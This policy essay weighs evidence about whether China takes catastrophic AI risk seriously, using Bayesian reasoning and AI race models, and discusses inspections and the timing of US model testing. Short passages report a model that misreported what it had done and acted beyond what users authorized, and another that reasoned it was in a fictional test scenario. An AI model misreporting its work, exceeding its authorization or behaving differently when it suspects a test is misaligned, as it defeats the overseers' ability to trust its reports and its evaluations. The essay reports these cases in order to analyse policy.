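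The ranking is more robust for some observations than for others. If an indifferent Beijing would accept inspection 10 percent of the time instead of 4, seeing it accept would still be worth 1.8 points, more than any other observation in the table. But if an indifferent Beijing would halt a release 8 percent of the time, perhaps to impress foreigners, seeing it halt one would be worth nothing.

### Acceptance of inspection

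Washington would know if China consented to inspection, because the United States would be a party to the deal. A government planning a secret training run would also have a strong reason to refuse inspection.

By December 2026, there was no public sign that Beijing had let foreign inspectors into a data center or an AI company. The nearest thing was an independent assessment of a DeepSeek model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4 Pro model, and that Concordia published the results on November 25. This is better than anything DeepSeek had shown when the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for risk assessment earlier in the year. But DeepSeek chose the assessor, which is also Chinese, and an assessment of one model can't reveal what else the company is training. The assessment is evidence about DeepSeek's safety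 posture, but it is nearly useless for judging the Politburo.

A Chinese refusal would be less informative than acceptance. On the table's figures, the ratio for not accepting is 0.60 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.63, which lowers the chance that Beijing is serious to 0.29. Hedging is still best at that probability, because a serious government might also refuse inspectors for fear that they would steal its technology. Evidence of weak safeguards, with a ratio of 0.78, would further reduce the chance to just under 0.25. An official who considered the two pieces of evidence independent would then very narrowly favor racing over hedging.

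### A halted training run or release

American companies made costly halts in the fall of 2026. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than before on two kinds of safety test. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and sometimes carried on with tasks beyond what users had authorized. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards.

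China's closest case is Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The precedent matters for Chinese industry, but Z.ai probably lost little by the delay and made the decision itself. A halt would be strong evidence about Beijing only if officials ordered it, or at least kept backing it while a rival took the customers.

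As of December 2026, no such halt by Chinese officials was publicly known. Outsiders might miss a halt to a training run, since they would see only that a model arrived late or not at all.

### Binding tests and a recorded refusal

In late 2026, Chinese officials were preparing more safety standards to cover AI systems from development to deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). They had not published finished rules or given a date. Mills (2026) adds in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a new version of the national AI safety framework from September extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models.

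A Chinese rule about catastrophic risk would be only modest evidence that the government is concerned about it, because an indifferent government might write one to look responsible and never use it. A recorded case of the government blocking a model over catastrophic risk would be stronger evidence, because that decision would put a Chinese company at a disadvantage.

No refusal of this kind was on record by December 2026. The penalties Mills describes were against apps such as Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labeling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

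China would also need someone to run the tests. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA was not set up to test frontier models independently, although some of its member institutes do test them. If Beijing gave one of those institutes the power to block a release, Americans could watch to see whether it ever used that power.

A record with no refusals could mean that the tests are too easy or that companies fix their models before submitting them. Officials could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing how many models failed on the first attempt.

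### Stopping open weights

Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights, so Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference is sound, but it covers only those models. A government that accepts today's risk could still be willing to give something up to avoid a worse one.

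Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that some analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models closed in on the frontier. But as of October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to continue releasing models openly. By December 2026, no Chinese authority was publicly known to have blocked a release of weights for safety reasons.

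If Beijing blocks the open release of a model, its reason will matter a great deal. Webster says open models bring China goodwill abroad, business for its cloud companies, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve all their users. A ban would give up some of these benefits, but it would also push customers toward paid services.

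Webster thinks a threat to Chinese computer networks could plausibly trigger a crackdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because China already monitors its internet closely. A ban after attacks on Chinese hospitals would show that Beijing acts on AI dangers once they hurt China. It would be decent evidence of how Beijing would respond to cyberattacks, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to the risk of a pathogen or an AI escape that hasn't happened yet.

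The versions of a model that a ban covers can help distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one. If officials blocked the public weights on safety grounds but let the company sell unrestricted access to foreigners, the commercial explanation would be more convincing. Private rules can also leave safety gaps. Under the license described in *GLM-5.3*, an organization needs a security review only if it has more than $10 billion in annual revenue and wants to offer the model as a service to others. This requirement covers large cloud companies but not criminals who download the model.

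Chinese companies are also limiting their models voluntarily. Tencent removed material on building attacks, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data of its open model Hy4, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026). Moonshot had limited the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model the month before. Filtering makes the developer's model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills, and users can't restore the missing knowledge just by removing refusals. But neither company stopped a release, and the report does not mention any order from Beijing.

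### DeepSeek's vanishing policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it would decide whether to release a model's weights. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The company would test every model intended for open release without the filters it adds to its own service, as an attacker would run it.

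In each area, DeepSeek would compare the new model with existing ones. A model weaker than the best open-weight model needs only an ordinary evaluation. A model that matches or beats it but falls short of the frontier needs an analysis of how close it comes to certain red lines. A model that matches the frontier stays closed unless that analysis shows an adequate safety margin. According to 刘, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights in the two higher tiers.

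观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day. The article gives no reason. DeepSeek might have published too early, or someone in the company or the government might have objected. Any of these could happen whether Beijing is serious or indifferent.

The policy also has a loophole that would remain if DeepSeek restored it. The lowest tier depends on what other companies have released, so DeepSeek's next model could drop from the middle tier to the lowest just because Moonshot published a stronger model first. This makes some sense, since attackers could then use Moonshot's model anyway. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to approve.

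Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance. DeepSeek would record the safety margin internally, and the committee consists of its own staff, joined by outside experts only when needed. The process will be properly tested the first time DeepSeek wants to release a strong model and the committee objects.

### Signs of indifference

Discovering a large secret Chinese state project to build AGI would strengthen the case for the United States to race, but even a government serious about a deal might run such a project before signing one, in case the United States refused to stop. If a serious government is one-third as likely as an unserious one to do so, the discovery would lower the probability that Beijing is serious from 0.4 to 0.18. The same discovery would be much stronger evidence against Beijing's seriousness after it had signed a limit, because a serious government would then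 have had a reason to stop. As of December 2026, no public evidence had established that such a project existed.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. If Chinese officials knowingly let a company do this without human checks, that would suggest indifference to the risks. But a government that took the risks seriously might still wait for a deal before restraining its companies, and American companies are automating their research too. The ratio of 0.5 only makes racing and hedging score the same for the United States. As of December 2026, no outsider had shown that a Chinese company was running such research without oversight. Washington still has good reason to look, because fast automated progress could shrink the American lead whatever Beijing intends.

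Suppressed warnings are the strongest sign of indifference in the table. A government that took the risks seriously might keep a failed pathogen test secret, but it probably wouldn't approve the model's release. No suppressed warning of this kind was publicly known by December 2026. The removal of DeepSeek's policy doesn't count, because the policy contained rules for future decisions, not a warning about a particular model.

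The absence of the four signs of seriousness is also weak evidence that Beijing isn't serious. Suppose that, even without an American offer, the probability that Beijing would already have shown at least one sign is 0.2 if it is serious and 0.05 if it is indifferent. The likelihood ratio for seeing none is then 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which lowers the probability of seriousness from 0.4 to 0.36. Someone who included this absence in their starting estimate shouldn't count it again.

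### Why much-cited evidence moves little

Speeches get the most attention, but their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Eight independent speeches with the ratio used earlier would together justify restraint, but Xi's speeches repeat one another, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

Official Chinese statements can also support opposing policies. In July 2026, Xi called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. In the same speech, Xi asked for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has long held that development and security deserve equal emphasis, so officials can cite it to defend either releasing a model's weights or banning their release.

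Refusal rates are more informative to Americans about what a criminal could do with a model. Three independent findings of weak safeguards, each with a ratio of 0.78, would together be enough to cross the racing threshold. But if DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all have weak safeguards because Beijing has no rule on the subject, their results should count roughly as one finding.

The benchmark gap has a ratio of about 1, since Chinese models could be six months behind under either kind of government, but it does affect the payoffs. If the American lead grew enough to raise the score for restraint against an indifferent Beijing from 0 to 20, restraint would become the best choice above a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.625. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would then be enough to raise the US estimate to that threshold. A CAISI report could therefore make a Chinese concession more likely to justify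 restraint, even if the report revealed nothing about China's motives.

### The argument that intent is irrelevant

Some people would object that learning what Beijing wants can't improve US policy, because the American lead and competition among companies determine what the United States can do.

Events in late 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI gave up a release and Anthropic delayed a training run without any Chinese promise to do the same. 刘 reports that OpenAI had also paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic's delay of about two months was shorter than most estimates of the American lead, so a government that wanted pauses that long could order them whether or not Beijing was serious.

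In the worked example, the objection holds completely in two cases. If the lead were so long that restraint scored more than 60 against an indifferent Beijing, the United States should choose restraint whatever it believed about Beijing. Inspections that caught cheating early enough could have the same effect. In the second case, neither a deal nor a hedge scores more than 40 against a serious Beijing, so racing is always at least as good. Someone who sees no great danger in fast AI progress might well choose scores like those in the second case.

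If the United States leads by several months and there is a real fear of catastrophe, neither extreme fits. Chinese developers could overtake American ones during an 18-month halt, so the decision to stop would depend heavily on whether Beijing would stop too and could prove it.

The version based on competition is harder to dismiss. American companies might block any binding limit, however sincere Beijing was. That would rule out restraint and leave Washington to choose between racing and hedging. Beijing's intent would still matter at the 0.25 threshold, but perfect information would be worth only 6 points instead of 18, and evidence that Beijing was serious would not change the decision.

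Competition also affects how Americans should read Chinese companies' promises. Both 刘 and 观察者网 question whether DeepSeek would follow its policy when safety conflicted with profit. A company that is the only one to hold back a model may lose customers to Alibaba or Moonshot, while a government can make all of them wait. The more competition drives Chinese developers, the more a deal depends on whether Beijing is willing to restrain them.

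## When learning about a rival makes the race more dangerous

A lone decision-maker never does worse on average by looking at free evidence first. But two rivals can do worse when they learn about each other, because each changes its behavior and expects the other to do the same. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each believe they are well ahead, and both take their time over safety tests. If they then learn that they are level, both may rush the tests, which would put both in more danger even though the information was accurate.

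### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

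A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners on safety. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

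If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all teams choose the same safety. If each team knows only its own, stronger teams are more careful, because they are likely to win anyway. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

For example, if two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, and each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half its capability. A leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public and the runner-up is at 1.3, the runner-up would drop nearly all its precautions for a chance to win. The leader can then keep a safety of only 0.2 without losing its lead, and the risk rises to 80 percent. If the runner-up were at 0.5 instead, the leader could be completely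 safe.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, information increases the danger, but the third row is an exception. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public reduces the risk whenever μ is below about 1.67. This is because weak teams take big risks when they don't know their rivals' capabilities, and a team with a clear lead can take fewer risks when capabilities are public.

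A race among five teams is much more dangerous than a race between two, and with five it hardly matters whether capabilities are public. This is relevant to China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with one another as well as with American companies.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but governments can't choose it because developers can test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

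### When only one side learns

Spying often informs only one side, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not consider. Suppose one of the two teams in the table's first row secretly learns the other's capability, while the other carries on as before. If the spying team is ahead, it learns how much safety it can keep and still win, and the average risk falls from 33 to 17 percent. If it is behind, it learns how far it must cut safety to win, and the risk rises to 50 percent. The spying team benefits either way, as the theory for a lone decision-maker predicts.

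On these numbers, American agencies would reduce the danger by quietly studying weaker Chinese developers, provided that American companies used the knowledge to be more careful. Publishing the same findings could increase the danger. Chinese spying on a stronger American company could also increase it, most of all if the Chinese company was so far behind that it could win only by dropping nearly all its precautions.

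### When disclosure reduces the risk

In the model above, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If state *i*'s score is *kᵢ*, its chance of beating state *j* is:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-m(k_i - k_j)]}$$

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. Suppose two states are equally capable and equally careful, and one then cuts its safety by 0.2. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent if *m* is 1, to 77 percent if *m* is 6, and to 98 percent if *m* is 20.

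Disclosure leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so the reduction in competition is the stronger effect. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above. The added danger can be small, though. For the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

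Whether it is safe to publish the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends partly on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead matters. If a lead of a few months would let one country automate its AI research and stay ahead permanently, the race is highly decisive and disclosure could be dangerous. Chan believes Chinese policymakers expect the gains to come mainly from spreading AI through factories and hospitals, in which case a small lead would matter much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, so a CAISI report that calms both countries one year might alarm them a few years later.

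Two Cold War cases illustrate the model. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving they had them, and Americans who believed they were behind built more. By contrast, everyone could see that Sputnik was in orbit in October 1957. The United States was close behind, gave its own satellite program a higher priority, and launched a satellite four months later.

These cases are weak tests because one was picked for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. South Africa's secret nuclear program is used as an example of a small gap, although the United States had built its first bomb more than 30 years before South Africa did.

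### Rivals who can respond

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. If rivals can watch each other and respond, secrecy can be more dangerous than openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. In its model, each firm may be willing to go no faster than safety research allows, as long as the other does the same.

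But a firm can cheat if its newest models stay hidden for a while. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of hidden racing gives the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race no matter how quickly they could detect cheating. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if they can detect cheating quickly enough. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last even if detection takes a long time.

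Faster detection does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. A somewhat shorter delay can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, which may prevent either from stopping early. If the delay is shorter still, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again. This reversal occurs when the firms moderately trust each other's rationality.

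*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause by two leading AI powers. Each country's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so as the pause goes on, a secret training run would reach the frontier sooner and leave the other country less time to respond. With illustrative numbers, the deal stays worthwhile to both countries for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring took half the resources. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspections can also make a country easier to attack.

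### Inspections that help an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that a deal transparent enough to deter cheating may also reveal military secrets, which can tempt the other side to attack or build more weapons. Suppose the United States needed inspections that would catch at least 60 percent of Chinese violations, but any that caught more than 40 percent would leave China dangerously exposed. No level of inspection would satisfy both countries. If a less intrusive method raised China's limit to 70 percent, inspections that caught between 60 and 70 percent of violations would work.

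Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only violations, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspections could be as thorough as necessary at no risk to the inspected country.

By one account, Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in Iraq because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him, even though he no longer had banned weapons to hide. Inspectors therefore couldn't reassure the world that his programs had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them as a check on Germany. Governments had more success in limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

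AI data centers are large and hard to hide, like warships, but like weapons laboratories they may contain secret model weights, valuable training methods and military work. A state-owned site would probably be harder to open to inspectors than a commercial one with few other secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the security risk also depends on who the inspectors are. Inspectors from a third country might worry Beijing less than Americans would, but Washington might trust their findings less.

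*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centers are and what their internal models can do. This could prepare the way for inspections and show each country whether the other was close to building something catastrophic, but it would also give each country a list of targets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a notice for a seminar by Vaynman, makes the same general point about information used to monitor a deal.

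Secret collection could cause similar alarm. The satellite images that help analysts estimate a data center's computing power would also help a saboteur. Fudenberg and Koh note that some American writers have openly discussed threatening to sabotage or destroy data centers to sustain US–China cooperation. If Chinese officials caught Americans mapping a site's power supply, they could reasonably suspect them of preparing an attack. They might then move the work underground, which would make a later agreement harder to check.

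### How politics changes the effect of a finding

In the race models, a leader that learns it has a large lead becomes more careful, but the reaction to CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek didn't fit that pattern. CAISI found DeepSeek's best model behind the best American one on almost every benchmark. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind," though "far" was his own judgment.

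Lutnick didn't suggest that the lead gave American companies more time for safety. The same announcement reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. A politician who wanted to alarm the public could have quoted that figure instead.

In November 2026, two House committees pointed to a much smaller gap in hacking ability and recommended building an American alternative to Chinese open models. By then, officials had used both a large gap and a small one to argue for greater American effort. A more accurate estimate won't make the race safer if officials draw the same conclusion from every estimate.

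Fear of losing can also make officials accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. A published estimate could strengthen that fear in Washington if it showed China catching up, or in Beijing if it showed China falling further behind.

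Chinese leaders who read that they are far behind might also stop trying to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a summary of another race model, reports that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Beijing might give its companies more chips and fewer rules if it thought the gap was small enough to close.

### Learning about safety practice

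Learning about a rival's precautions can make the race safer, even when learning about its capability makes it more dangerous. In the earlier example, the leader at 1.5 had to hold its safety down to 0.2 to beat a rival known to be at 1.3. If that rival could prove that it would keep its safety at 0.65 or higher, its score could be no more than 0.65, and the leader could raise its own safety to just under 0.85 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 15 percent.

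The proof would have to be binding. A promise that the rival could secretly break would give the leader little reason to relax, and evidence of the rival's current precautions would give only slightly more. This favors agreements with ongoing checks on how developers test and release their models.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that learning a rival is taking safety risks may make a competitor more likely to take them too. In the experiment, pairs of people raced by repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Each unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended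 to take more risks than players who were ahead.

The experiment is only modest evidence. Its planned comparison found no difference in unsafe moves between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and the other patterns came from exploratory analyses afterward. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. Still, the result suggests a problem with publishing only failures. American companies that repeatedly read about weak Chinese safeguards might conclude that their own caution was pointless.

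Hiding those failures would also do harm, because businesses need to know which models are easy to hijack. CAISI could reduce the problem by giving equal prominence to good results, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. Beijing could help by letting outsiders confirm precautions they can't currently see.

### What the race models leave out

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues take what each side knows as given. Nobody in them chooses to spy, publish or bluff, so they can't predict whether Beijing would hide its progress or exaggerate it. They also assume the information is true, but a Chinese company that faked a high benchmark score could start the same dangerous sprint as one that had really caught up.

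In both models, safety work slows a developer down without making it more competitive. This is often realistic, since testing takes time, but some safety work, such as preventing hijacking, also helps a company win customers. Disclosure could also speed up the follower by revealing how the leader built its system, an effect that neither model includes.

The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, though a company in second place could release a dangerous AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which both sides' precautions affect the chance of disaster, and found that the risk was higher. Each side received less of the benefit from its own safety work, so it did less of that work.

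A country can also have several competing AI developers. The White House could learn that China is far behind and still be unable to make OpenAI or Anthropic slow down, and those companies may worry more about each other than about DeepSeek.

Finally, neither race model allows the rivals to negotiate. Two governments that learned they were evenly matched might race harder, or they might realize that neither could expect to win safely, and agree to limits that both could verify.

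## How much to spend on learning and how much on hedging

Washington can try to find out whether Beijing is serious, or it can improve its hedge. Success at one often reduces the value of the other.

### How a better hedge replaces learning

In the worked example, hedging scores 70 if Beijing is serious and 50 if it is indifferent. If a well-staffed alert channel and shared testing methods raised those scores to 85 and 55, hedging would be worth 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 55 = 67. Someone with perfect information could still expect 76, so the value of that information would fall from 18 points to 9.

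The team that is right 80 percent of the time would no longer add any value, because hedging would be the best choice whichever verdict it gave. After a "serious" verdict, hedging would score 76.8 and restraint 72.7. After an "indifferent" verdict, hedging would score 59.3 and racing 57.1.

| Hedge scores (serious / indifferent) | Value of hedging | Perfect information | 80 percent team | 90 percent team |
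|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 50 | 58 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 77.5 / 52.5 | 62.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 85 / 55 | 67 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

With the original hedge, a government that followed the 80 percent team would never hedge and could expect 64 points. A better hedge wouldn't help that government until hedging alone was worth 64 points. Until then, each point added to the hedge's value reduces the team's value by one point.

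The better hedge adds 9 points and the team adds 6, but both together add only 9, so a government should buy only one. It should choose the hedge unless the hedge costs over 3 points more than the team.

Some protective spending doesn't reduce the value of learning. A vaccine stockpile would help whether the United States raced, showed restraint or hedged. If the stockpile raised every score by 10, the value of any finding would stay the same because the differences between the options wouldn't change. Spending that limits the damage from a failed deal can even make findings more valuable. If restraint scored 20 instead of 0 against an indifferent Beijing, the 80 percent team would be worth 8.4 points instead of 6, because a false "serious" verdict would do less harm.

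### Hedging while waiting for an answer

Hedging and learning can also support each other over time, because a hedge can keep other options open until findings arrive. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) introduced this idea in environmental economics. The OECD calls the gain "quasi-option value," the value of what someone learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

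Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later, but can never restore. The owner will learn what the land is worth, developed or wild, before the second period. Let *θ* stand for what the owner doesn't yet know, and let B₂(1,*θ*) and B₂(0,*θ*) be the second-period benefits of developed and wild land. With E as the average over all possible values of *θ*, the option value of leaving the land wild for now is:

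$$E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

This has the same form as the expected value of perfect information, and it can't be negative. Fisher points out that the option to wait has value only if the owner learns something in the meantime, and that what they learn has value only if they can still choose.

An American race might be hard to reverse if Beijing responded by ending talks and hiding its data centers. An adviser who scores hedging at 60 and 40 instead of 70 and 50 would value hedging at 48 and racing at 52, and so would race if the choice were final. Suppose, though, that each policy's score accrues evenly over two years, and that the United States can switch from hedging after the first year but can't stop racing once it starts.

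| What arrives after the first year | Hedge, then choose | Race from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No findings | 24 + 26 = 50 | 52 |
| Verdict from the 60 percent team | 24 + 26 = 50 | 52 |
| Verdict from the 80 percent team | 24 + 32 = 56 | 52 |
| Perfect information | 24 + 38 = 62 | 52 |

This adviser should hedge for a year only if good findings are on the way, so cutting the intelligence budget would also remove the adviser's reason to hedge.

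Waiting can do more harm than the example assumes. If Chinese companies caught up enough during the first year to lower every later score by 10, hedging and then following the 80 percent team would be worth 51, and the adviser should race immediately. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for staying flexible can also fail for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

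### Findings that arrive too late

If the team with 80 percent accuracy has a 50 percent chance of reporting after the choice is final, its value falls from 6 points to 3. Speed can therefore matter more than accuracy. A team with 90 percent accuracy but only a 40 percent chance of finishing in time is worth 4.8 points, less than the 6 points for a team with 80 percent accuracy that is certain to finish in time.

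Some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027. If it does, the United States may have to make its main choices within about a year. An agency that starts recruiting sources inside Chinese companies now, in late 2026, could easily get its first reliable report after those choices have been made.

Model tests are faster, but their results soon go out of date. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. The best Chinese models are perhaps six months behind American ones, so a month of testing takes up about a sixth of the time available to respond.

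Officials can also cause the delay. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

Early warnings have gone unused before. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, as the House Homeland Security Committee recalls, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that DeepSeek seemed to surprise many policymakers even though some public sources had written about its importance months earlier. More spending on information would probably have helped little in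 either case.

In the worked example, if the team with 80 percent accuracy always delivered its findings in time, instead of half the time, that would add 3 points. Raising its accuracy to 90 percent would add the same amount if half its reports still came too late. Prompt publication and quick decisions may be much cheaper than better intelligence. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends contingency plans that let officials act quickly when a risk appears. For example, officials could decide now what they would do if an open-weight Chinese model gave expert help with pathogens.

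### The 72-hour proposal

*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, makes the most specific proposal for faster testing. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Officials would receive any classified or confidential parts within 96 hours. The assessments would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven leading developers.

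CAISI would use a standard set of tests covering at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. CNAS argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than letting American companies adopt a model that no independent tester has examined. When CNAS made the proposal, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after the testing ended.

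The deadline makes most sense for companies choosing a model. A start-up can switch models fairly easily, but a large company may find it expensive to switch once it has built its software and testing around one. A rough warning in the first week could therefore be more useful to a company making this choice than a thorough report in the second month.

Testers can't do much in three days, however. The quick assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber tasks. Haste also makes setup errors more likely, and developers could easily prepare for a fixed set of tests. Models may also recognize the tests. Chow describes DeepSeek's V4 Pro reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. CAISI could reduce these problems by keeping some tests secret and following each quick assessment with a fuller one.

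Chinese critics object to the proposal's purpose. The magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*, introducing its translation of the CNAS report, argues that the threats alleged in the report ultimately serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. Supporters of testing do want to use the results this way. Just Security proposes using them as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models, and also urges the United States to "go on offense" against the developers. The results can still be correct, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests on downloaded weights. But using the results this way could make Beijing less willing to open its unreleased models to American testers.

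CNAS also wants testers to measure what Chinese models can do instead of how far they trail American ones. A hospital defending its network needs to know whether a criminal can use a model to break in, and a bigger American lead doesn't make the hospital safer. But an official considering a pause needs to know the size of the gap, so CAISI should keep estimating both the gap and what Chinese models can do.

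A 72-hour assessment would mainly improve the hedge, by telling Americans which attacks to prepare for.

### What wider testing would cost

Representative Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, twice its ceiling for 2026. Roll Call reported that he said even that was too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet know the right amount.

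CNAS recommends at least $10 million to $20 million a year just for CAISI's work on Chinese models. Egan and colleagues drew up a more detailed budget for the whole center, totaling $59.2 million a year. It would pay for 100 staff at $342,000 each, including benefits and overhead, plus $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing budget would cover 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

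The staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts, ten people to monitor Communist Party influence in models, and five to monitor risks from foreign adversaries. These priorities look wrong for an official worried about catastrophe, because the plan assigns ten people to study political bias but nobody specifically to find out what Chinese developers test before a release.

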